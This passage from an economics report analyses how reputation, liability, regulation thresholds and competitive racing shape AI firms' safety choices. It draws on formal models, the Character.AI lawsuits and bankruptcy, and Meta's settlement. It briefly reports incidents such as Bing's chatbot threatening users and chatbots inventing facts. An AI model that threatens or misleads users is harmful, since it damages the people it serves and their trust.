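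This example uses Bar-Isaac's formulas and assumes that the products are close substitutes, that the careless version has a quality index of 0.75 against 1 for the careful one, and that quality costs a fifth of the highest price anyone would pay. With no rivals, the firm keeps selling the careful version if its discount rate is below 21.5% per period. The limit rises to 27.2% with two rivals, so even a less patient firm would stay careful, but it falls to 17.2% with ten. A monopolist that loses its reputation can still sell the careless version to people who have no alternative, whereas two rivals would take most of that business away. With ten rivals, a good reputation earns so little that it is hardly worth protecting.

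Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, which may be few enough for competition to support quality. That would apply only to quality that customers can see, and nobody has measured how many competitors it would take for the effect to reverse among chatbots.

### How a laxer standard helps an entrant win

If reputation restrains incumbents more than entrants, it may also affect which of them wins the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each train a very simple AI system. In the model, one ideal rule gives the most useful answer to a query and another gives the safest. Each company labels a fraction α of its training examples with useful answers and the rest with safe ones. It then fits a single linear rule to the mixture by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Users choose whichever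 system performs better.

A company's reputation suffers if its system strays too far from the safe rule. The limit is lower for the incumbent (τ_I) than for the entrant (τ_E), so the incumbent has to be safer. The market-entry threshold, N_E*, is the minimum number of training examples the entrant needs to perform at least as well as the incumbent without damaging its own reputation.

Surprisingly, N_E* is finite even if the incumbent has unlimited data. More data lets the incumbent learn its chosen mixture of answers more precisely, but the mixture itself limits its performance. Let L be the average squared gap between the two ideal rules. With unlimited data, the incumbent's safety violation is α²L and its performance loss is (1 − α)²L. If L is 1 and τ_I is 0.64, the incumbent can't set α above 0.8, so its performance loss is at least 0.2², or 0.04, however much data it has.

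In the simplest version of the model the entrant has no safety limit, so it labels every example with the useful answer. Its only errors come from having too little data, and these shrink towards zero as it collects more. At some point they fall below 0.04, and users switch. Up to a constant factor, the threshold is

(√L − √τ_I)^(−2/ν)

where ν measures how fast errors fall as data grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues took a value of 0.34 from research on language models. With that value, tightening the incumbent's limit from 0.81 to 0.64 cuts the amount of data the entrant needs by a factor of about 59. Public pressure on the incumbent to be safer therefore makes it much easier for a less safe competitor to replace it.

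The result also holds in less extreme versions. If the incumbent has a finite amount of data, the entrant's threshold at first grows in proportion to that amount, then more slowly, and finally stops growing. If the entrant also has a safety limit, it can still win with finite data if its limit is looser than the incumbent's, but the amount of data it needs grows without bound as the two limits approach each other.

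The entrant's advantage comes entirely from Jagadeesan and colleagues' assumption that τ_I is smaller than τ_E. They made this assumption because some rules apply only to developers that use a lot of computing power, and because the public is more likely to discover faults in a system with many users. Both reasons are plausible, but they tested neither. If people forgave a trusted company more readily than an unknown one, τ_I would be larger than τ_E and the incumbent would have the advantage.

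The model also assumes that safety reduces performance. This assumption fits requests for dangerous information better than it fits factual accuracy, where the safer answer is often also the more useful one. The model also doesn't cover what happens after entry. An entrant that wins the incumbent's users will presumably come under the same scrutiny as the incumbent, so its laxer standard may not last. Jagadeesan and colleagues nevertheless warned of a race to the bottom for safety, since smaller companies can take business from larger ones by committing violations that the larger ones can't risk.

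### Galactica, ChatGPT and Tay

Two releases in November 2022 look like a natural test of that assumption. On 15 November, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Scientists soon posted examples of nonsense it had written in an authoritative style, and Meta took the demo down within three days. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, also invented facts and references, and within a week the programming site Stack Overflow had banned answers written with it because too many were wrong. But a million people signed up in the first five days, and OpenAI kept it running.

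Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose from systems that make things up. This fits the idea that the public holds famous companies to a stricter standard. But Meta and OpenAI also made different promises about their products. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientific work, to an audience whose job includes checking facts. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned users that it sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a firm cheats only if it delivers less than it promised, and OpenAI had promised less. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of a company's fame from the effect of how it presented its product.

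Microsoft's experience with Tay, the chatbot it withdrew in 2016 over racist messages, suggests that the damage from such failures can be brief. By the end of that year Microsoft had released another chatbot, Zo, which avoided subjects such as politics. When its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft shortened its conversations and left it online. The company's reputation was hardly less valuable in 2023 than in 2016, but the commercial value of a chatbot had risen, which raised B and F in the launch condition, so a similar embarrassment no longer justified a withdrawal.

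These are famous cases, which may make reputation look more powerful than it is. *RealHarm* (2025), a broader collection of failures by deployed language models, has a similar bias because it includes only publicly reported failures. Almost 90% of its incidents damaged the deploying organisation's reputation. Even in this selection, the damage was severe in only about a fifth of those incidents. In the severe cases, the organisation often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with Tay.

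### What AI failures have cost

According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 firms cite AI-related reputational risk, more than cite any other AI risk. There are fewer measurements of the actual losses from reputational damage. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) observed that research has mainly studied how AI benefits firms, and that much less is known about how markets price its drawbacks.

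The most relevant study is *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. It compared each company's share price around the date of the failure with the price expected from wider market movements, and found that share prices fell. More recent failures led to larger falls. Investors reacted most to failures of accuracy, which customers notice most easily, followed by safety, privacy and fairness in that order.

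Song and colleagues also found that small firms' share prices fell by a larger percentage than those of large firms, but incumbents can still lose more money. A 1% fall costs a company worth $3 trillion $30 billion, while a 10% fall costs a company worth $1 billion $100 million. The launch condition depends on how the loss compares with the profit from the release. If one AI product makes up most of a small company's business, both the loss and the gain will be large relative to its size, and it may be as cautious as a large company. Small listed companies also differ from start-ups, most of which have no share price to study.

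*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21% at five American firms after AI incidents. With only five firms, one very large loss can easily skew the average. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without, so some may already have been in financial trouble.

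*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to trace how news about AI risks affected share returns, and found that the effect depended on the kind of risk. Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Similarly, if the public comes to expect chatbots to make mistakes, a company's R for such mistakes will fall even if the mistakes are as frequent as before.

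None of this shows that the losses lasted. An event study usually covers a few days, so it measures how much investors expect the failure to cost, not how many customers eventually left. Alphabet's shares, for example, fell sharply after Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, but Google kept its dominance in search. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries became notorious for advising people to put glue on pizza. A year later, Google gave evidence in court that the summaries had increased the number of searches.

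OpenAI has had many more failures than Galactica did. Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more AI incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, yet its user numbers have kept growing. It has more incidents partly because it has more users, and we don't know how many users it would have had with a cleaner record. But if customers punished visible failures as severely as they do in Hörner's equilibrium, OpenAI would have lost its users long ago. For ordinary chatbot errors, R seems to be real but modest, and executives in 2022 seem to have overestimated it.

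### Harm that customers don't punish

Reputation restrains a firm only if customers who can switch learn about the harm, care about it and blame the right company. The second condition often isn't met when the harm falls on third parties, because customers may still be satisfied with the product and the victims aren't customers who could leave.

Allmendinger and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how often such harm costs the company anything. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that would matter to them. The researchers checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 AI incidents had ever disclosed the type of risk involved. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The same gap appeared within individual companies.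 Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before the incident for 66% of its system failures and for none of the harms to society.

In one of the incidents, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets couldn't retaliate by taking their business elsewhere, and readers who never saw the articles had no reason to complain. The simplest explanation for the missing disclosures is that this kind of harm rarely costs the company money. However, Allmendinger and colleagues observed only disclosures, so companies may have lost money they didn't report. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

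Being large may even weaken the incentive. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple before only 12 of 72, although many of these incidents harmed the companies themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. If so, a diversified firm's other products limit the damage from each failure, whereas in the umbrella branding argument they give the firm more to lose.

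When firms did act on harm to others, they usually did so under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta, for instance, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Publicity can also raise d by exposing hidden faults. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that published differences in error rates between groups of people, which AI providers then narrowed.

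Publicity does little to deter a firm if nobody can trace the harm to it. Someone planning an attack might consult several chatbots and a search engine, and investigators might never find out which of them provided the crucial help. Tracing is even harder when anyone can download a model's weights, since other people can alter the model and offer it under a new name. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone connects a failure with the firm, the firm will treat an R of 40 as 2. This discount applies to incumbents and entrants alike, so it removes much of the difference between them for the harms that are hardest to trace.

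In other cases people know that an AI system caused the harm but blame AI companies in general. Klein and Leffler noted that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, every firm in the industry loses some sales when one sells a poor product, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. There is a hint of this in the study of five financial firms, where AI incidents were followed by a 0.13% fall in the wider financial industry over three days.

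Shared blame costs large firms more than small ones. Suppose a scandal costs the chatbot industry $100 million in future profit, spread in proportion to market share. Whether or not it caused the scandal, a firm with 85% of the market, OpenAI's estimate of its own US share, would lose $85 million. A start-up with 1% would lose only $1 million even if it was responsible, and its competitors would lose the other $99 million. Dominant firms therefore have a financial interest in how carefully their smaller rivals behave. For markets in which competition undermines quality, Kranton proposed an industry association that sets standards and punishes members who break them. Such an association could also restrict entry, so a start-up might reasonably suspect incumbents of promoting safety partly to protect their market share.

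## Liability, bankruptcy and which firms the law reaches

People who aren't a firm's customers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue. The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm only up to the amount a court could collect, which is the smaller of the damages, D, and the firm's assets, A.

### Why care falls with assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how a firm's limited assets affect its behaviour. A firm with $30,000 loses the same $30,000 whether it causes $30,000 of harm or $100,000.

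In the model, a firm spends x on care, and spending more lowers q(x), the chance of an accident. The best level of care for society minimises x + q(x)D. But if A is less than D, a firm that considers only its own expected losses minimises x + q(x)A.

Suppose a failure would do $500 million of harm, and the chance of one is 0.2/(1 + x), where x is the amount the firm spends on care, in millions of dollars. The table shows how much care firms of different sizes would take under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful.

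| Assets, $ million | Care, $ million | Chance of failure | Care plus expected harm, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 9 | 2% | 19 |
| 125 | 4 | 4% | 24 |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 51 |
| 5 or less | 0 | 20% | 100 |

A firm with $125 million, a quarter of what it might owe, takes less than half the ideal amount of care, which doubles its chance of failure. A firm with $5 million takes no care, because the first $1 million spent on care would save it only $500,000.

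Under a negligence rule, a firm owes nothing if it took proper care, which in this example costs $9 million. A firm with $180 million would take only $5 million of care under strict liability, at a total expected cost of $11 million. Under negligence it would spend the $9 million on proper care, because that is less than $11 million. Only firms with less than $125 million would still take too little care under negligence. American courts haven't settled which rule applies to chatbots.

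The prospect of bankruptcy also gives a firm one reason to spend more on testing, since victims can't later collect money it has already spent. If a firm has a 10% chance of a failure that would bankrupt it, a dollar spent on testing costs it only 90 cents on average, because one time in ten it would have lost the dollar anyway. Shavell left this effect out as unimportant, which seems right when the risk is small.

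A lack of assets distorts a firm's decision to release a product as well as the amount of care it takes. Shavell's example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the company has only $100 million to lose. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, because a firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It may therefore release a product whose remaining risk outweighs its benefits.

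### Moving hazards to small firms

Entrants with few assets will therefore tend to release riskier systems and test them less. For the same reason, rich firms have a reason to leave hazardous products to companies that couldn't pay for the damage. In a research project summary, Rausser described large firms moving dangerous processes into separate subsidiaries or buying from outside suppliers instead. These subsidiaries and suppliers usually have too little capital to survive an accident.

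Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour in industries where workers' exposure to a hazard may cause disease many years later. The delay gives a firm time to rearrange its business before anyone sues. They examined whether more small corporations entered the risky industries after changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made lawsuits a greater threat. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

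That is a large effect to attribute to one motive. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety in 1971, which may have changed the advantages of being small in the same industries. A count of small firms also doesn't show whether they caused more harm.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study, used differences in when and how American states made polluters strictly liable to study accidental releases of pollution. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which laws a state adopts. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of such firms had not necessarily grown. In states with strict liability, small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but for halogenated solvents the liability rule made no detectable difference.

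The evidence that small firms take on hazardous work is thus stronger than the evidence that large firms create small ones to escape lawsuits. AI start-ups also have obvious reasons to exist that are unrelated to liability.

### Investors, insurers and customers

A firm with few assets may still be careful if someone it depends on insists. Investors don't want to lose their money in a lawsuit, but they can't lose more than they put in, so their concern stops at about the same point as the firm's. Venture capital funds also expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes, so the added risk that a lawsuit bankrupts one of them may not trouble them much.

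A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may itself be sued if the system harms a patient, so it may demand test results and proof of insurance before it signs. A start-up selling to large customers such as hospitals or banks may therefore face a stricter standard than its own limited assets would lead it to adopt. A free consumer app has no customer with the bargaining power to make such demands.

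Insurers are a less reliable check on firms with little to lose, because those firms have less reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, when a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A firm that cares only about expected profit won't buy such a policy.

The government could make insurance compulsory. In the report's first worked example, the entrant would owe 30 but could pay only 5, and it tolerated up to a 62.5% chance of failure. If it had to buy full insurance at a price that reflected its risk, it would in effect pay for the whole 30 and would tolerate at most a 15.2% chance (5/33).

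This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. If every firm pays the same premium, a fully insured firm gains nothing from being careful and may take no care at all, which would be worse than leaving its own small assets at risk. An insurer can check whether a chatbot company verifies its users' ages. It would have more trouble judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, because it has no past claims on which to base an estimate.

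Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also considered letting only firms with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. Such a rule can improve firms' decisions, but it keeps out some firms that would have behaved well. A firm might be willing and able to pay $100,000 for the expected harm from its plant, yet not have the $2 million that the rule requires. A rule like this for AI would favour incumbents.

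### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters, is the closest thing to a test of these ideas in AI. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that the company held back from the public. They asked to release it in 2021, according to allegations summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November and launched their own chatbot about a year later.

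Shazeer gave a more commercial explanation in 2023, saying that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Garcia (2025), the mother of a boy who died after using the app, cited his 2023 interviews in testimony to the US Senate. In terms of the launch condition, the founders left a firm with very large R and A and launched a similar product at one where both were very small.

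Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI kept running the app.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google, and families in other states brought similar cases. Their claims included negligence and product liability.

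Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services. In May 2025 the court let the claims against Google proceed on two grounds, one of which was that it might have supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology and computing services that the app could not have run without. It would not have been enough that Character.AI used methods Google had published.

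The other ground was aiding and abetting. According to Garcia, Google's staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, so the court found it plausible that Google actually knew the product was defective. The court also considered the allegation that Google had tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs, because selling a routine service to any customer would not count as substantial help.

The court was ruling on allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that evidence of later safety improvements by either company could have changed the result. Google disagreed with the ruling and described the two companies as "entirely separate", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

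The court's reasoning could lead rich firms to supervise start-ups more closely or to keep their distance. Shavell thought that making a wealthier party liable would reduce risk if that party could control the one causing the harm. A company in Google's position might therefore insist on safety checks before helping a start-up. But it might instead sell everyone the same standard service without asking any questions, since close involvement exposed Google to the lawsuit.

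These claims never went to trial. Google, Character.AI and its founders settled Garcia's case in January 2026, and Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they had settled four others too. The defendants didn't disclose the terms and admitted no liability.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company was losing $8–9 million a month in August, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

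In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a bid of over $32 million for the app, its brand and its models at a December auction. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only $24.7 million of that bid was cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

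The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The buyer wouldn't take over the old debts, so people with claims against the company would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The cash from both bids comes to $44.7 million, or about five months of losses at the August rate. The data for sale covers 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to state attorneys general cited in Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). If more families sue over what happened before the sale, there may be little money left to pay them.

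Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but a start-up's valuation is a poor guide to what victims can collect, because much of it consists of expected profits, which may vanish just when a court awards damages.

Character.AI no longer had the $2.7 billion from Google either. The figures that Bot Mutiny took from 404 Media's reporting imply that the company spent about $245 million on computing between August 2024 and August 2026, less than a tenth of what Google paid, so most of the money probably went to shareholders. If so, they profited before the first families sued, which weakens the argument that investors will insist on safety.

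We don't know how much of the families' settlement Google paid, if any. If it paid most, liability fell mainly on the rich partner rather than the poor entrant, and the arrangement didn't protect Google as the theory suggests. There is also no proof that Google wanted such protection. Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, but Google had tried to keep the founders.

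The case also can't show that the prospect of bankruptcy made the founders less careful, because they may not have foreseen the harm. Legal pressure eventually had some effect. In October 2025, amid lawsuits and a federal inquiry, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. By then the app had been available for about three years.

### When the defendant can pay

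No AI developer has yet paid a comparable claim large enough to test a rich firm's assets, but Meta has settled one over social media. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that Facebook and Instagram had harmed young people (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* put the amount at "up to $17.1 billion". The claims concerned addictive design and the collection of children's data, so the settlement is evidence about a platform company's liability and not about chatbots.

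Meta's settlement payment is more than 300 times the combined value of the bids for Character.AI's assets. But it was only 1.17% of Meta's market value, according to *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* (Hong, 2026). For a company of that size, the law's limit is D, and A hardly matters.

But being able to pay didn't make Meta careful enough to avoid the lawsuit. Firms also discount damages for the chance that nobody will prove the harm and for the years a case takes. If executives had thought there was a 1 in 10 chance of paying $17 billion, the expected cost would have been $1.7 billion, compared with revenue of $201 billion in 2025 alone. Competition affected even the settlement. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the deal ties Meta's child-safety reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube.

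### Size thresholds in AI law

Regulation can apply to a firm before it does any harm, and Shavell listed it among the remedies for firms that are too poor to be deterred by damages. The main American laws on advanced AI instead put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must all publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework that sets out which tests and safeguards their most capable models need. Only these large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

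New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, as in California. The change exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model but sells almost nothing, which the spending test would have covered.

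The European Union's AI Act applies its rules on the most capable models regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine could hurt a small firm more than a 3% fine would hurt a large one, but only if the small firm has enough money to pay it.

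Entrants therefore have lighter obligations in California and New York, which supports one assumption of Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of laxer safety limits for entrants. Defenders of these thresholds usually argue that paperwork costs a small company proportionately more, and that few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The second argument weakens as training becomes cheaper.

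Character.AI's revenue, even at its peak monthly rate, was about $64 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the law by using a subsidiary. But an independent start-up that licenses its technology to Google isn't a subsidiary. SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots, applies to companies of any size and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

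Ordinary liability generally has no size threshold either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make the supplier of a defective component liable. Like the Florida ruling, this may give people harmed by a small firm's product a richer company to sue.

### When no firm could pay

Suing a richer company stops helping once the harm exceeds what any company owns. Shavell noted that harm from drug side effects, explosions or releases of radioactive material could exceed the assets of even large enterprises. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen that killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would be $10 trillion, nearly seven times Meta's market value at the time of its settlement.

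The incumbent in the first worked example had assets of 500 and, with no rival near, stood to gain 4 from release. If a failure did harm of 10,000, the incumbent would lose its 500 and a reputation worth 40, so it would accept a risk of up to 4/540, or 0.74%. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would accept only 0.04%, so it would tolerate about 19 times as much risk as it should. It would still be far more cautious than the entrant, which has 8 to lose in total and would accept a risk of 62.5%.

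Compulsory insurance can't close this gap, because insurers have limited assets too. Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties, which can deter people who can't afford to pay for the harm they cause.

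## Risk-taking by leaders and by firms that have fallen behind

Two firms with the same assets and reputation may still want to take different amounts of risk if one is ahead. The firm that is behind expects to lose if both carry on as they are, so it has little to lose from a gamble.

### A contest in which only a high score wins

Suppose users will choose the better of two chatbots, and the leader's will score 100 on whatever they care about. The follower's score follows a bell curve, and the follower can choose how adventurous its plan is. A more adventurous plan gives a wider spread of possible scores (a larger standard deviation).

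| Follower's plan | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Bold | 90 | 10 | 15.9% |
| Very bold | 90 | 20 | 30.9% |
| Very bold, with a worse average | 85 | 20 | 22.7% |

The first three plans are equally good on average, but the third is 13 times as likely to win as the first. The fourth is worse on average than the second but more likely to win. A score of 60 is no worse for the follower than a score of 95, because the follower loses with either score.

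The leader, by contrast, prefers less variability. If it averages 110 and needs 100 to stay ahead, widening its spread from 5 to 20 raises its chance of losing from 2.3% to 30.9%. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) likewise generally advises maximising variability from a weak position and minimising it from a strong one.

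This depends on the winner taking most of the profit. If profit rose in proportion to the score, the follower would gain nothing from a wider spread of scores with the same average.

### Races that last longer than one round

Real firms compete for years and can change their plans. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004 working paper; journal article 2007) models two players who continually choose how variable their progress will be but cannot change its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Profits have an upper and a lower limit, so a player near the top has little more to gain and a player near the bottom has little more to lose. Under some conditions, both players take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

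A laggard can also take a risk by doing something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models two laboratories that each choose between two research paths. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change. Suppose the better path works 50% of the time and the other 45%. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard has a 22.5% chance of gaining ground and a 27.5% chance of losing it. A laggard that is far behind may accept those odds because copying the leader would leave it where it is. The leader would rather take whatever path the laggard takes, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race. Since neither wants to be predictable, both choose partly at random, but the laggard takes the less promising path more often and on average falls further behind.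 This happens only if the paths are nearly as good as each other. If one is much better, both laboratories take it.

*Research and Development with Asymmetric Firm Sizes* (Rosen, 1991) models differences in firm size rather than position in a race. The large firm spends more on research than the small one but picks safer projects, which would explain why small firms make a disproportionate share of major innovations. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* has a similar result for position in a patent race. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path.

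In all these models, the follower can stay in the race however badly it is doing. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) lets firms quit and makes staying in costly. The follower then always takes the risky option, even if it slows progress on average, until it is so far behind that it gives up. The most desperate firms may therefore be the ones closest to quitting.

Liu also found that a leader that would normally avoid a risky option takes it when the follower is close to giving up and the option is slightly better on average than the safe one, because a lucky result would end the contest. *The Liability of Leading*, a study of the Tournament of Champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, provides some evidence that people in the lead also take excessive risks to keep their position. Quiz contestants are very different from AI companies, but the finding is a reason not to assume that leaders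 are always cautious.

### Gambling with other people's money

A firm in debt has another reason to gamble. Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million. A safe plan would leave it worth $90 million, all of which would go to the lenders. A gamble would leave it worth $150 million one time in three and $30 million otherwise, an average of $70 million. The shareholders get nothing from the safe plan but an average of $16.7 million from the gamble. The lenders' expected payment falls from $90 million to $53.3 million.

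This is close to Shavell's judgment-proof problem, with lenders in place of accident victims, except that lenders can charge more interest or forbid certain risks in the contract. AI start-ups that raise money by selling shares have fewer lenders to exploit. But a start-up with six months of cash left will probably close anyway if it can't find customers or new investors, so R, the future profit it would lose with its reputation, is already small.

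### Trading safety for speed

None of these models includes safety, which is the focus of *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so any team can speed up by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

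A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of a working AI, worth 0.4. Letting the leader win gives it an 80% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.4, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 and run an 80% risk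 of disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

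More teams make a disaster more likely here, mainly because the top two are usually closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

Knowing how capable each team is makes a race more dangerous, because teams can tell when they need to cut corners. A leader that sees a rival just behind it will take a large risk, while a team without this knowledge can only prepare for an average race. AI companies publish test scores for their models and can try one another's products, so they are probably closer to full knowledge than to none, although they may keep their best models private.

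In the model, weaker teams choose less safety. When there are two teams, each knows only its own capability, and e is 1, a team with capability 0.4 accepts an 80% risk of disaster and a team with 1.6 accepts 20%. But the stronger team still wins, so the leader causes any disaster. The follower adds to the risk by making the leader afraid of losing. This result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the first AI can cause a disaster, which suits a single decisive invention better than chatbots that many firms release every few months.

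### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 online participants who played an AI race game in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

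Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the strongest predictor was the opponent's previous move. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

The evidence about position is fairly weak. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether a higher maximum risk (90% rather than 60%) made people more careful and whether cautious people played more safely, and found neither effect. They looked at position afterwards. Its effect was statistically significant in one of their two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). That effect applied when both players had just played Safe, and the estimates imply a slight effect in the other direction for someone who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people who are behind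 are more willing to endanger others.

### When a gamble endangers other people

The whole literature on risky races has this gap between the risk that research fails and the risk that a product harms people. In Cabral's example, a laboratory chooses a ceramic for a superconductor. If it picks the wrong one, it wastes its own money and hurts nobody. An AI company that bets on an unusual training method is in much the same position, at least until it releases the result. If the bet fails, it has a poor model that few people will use.

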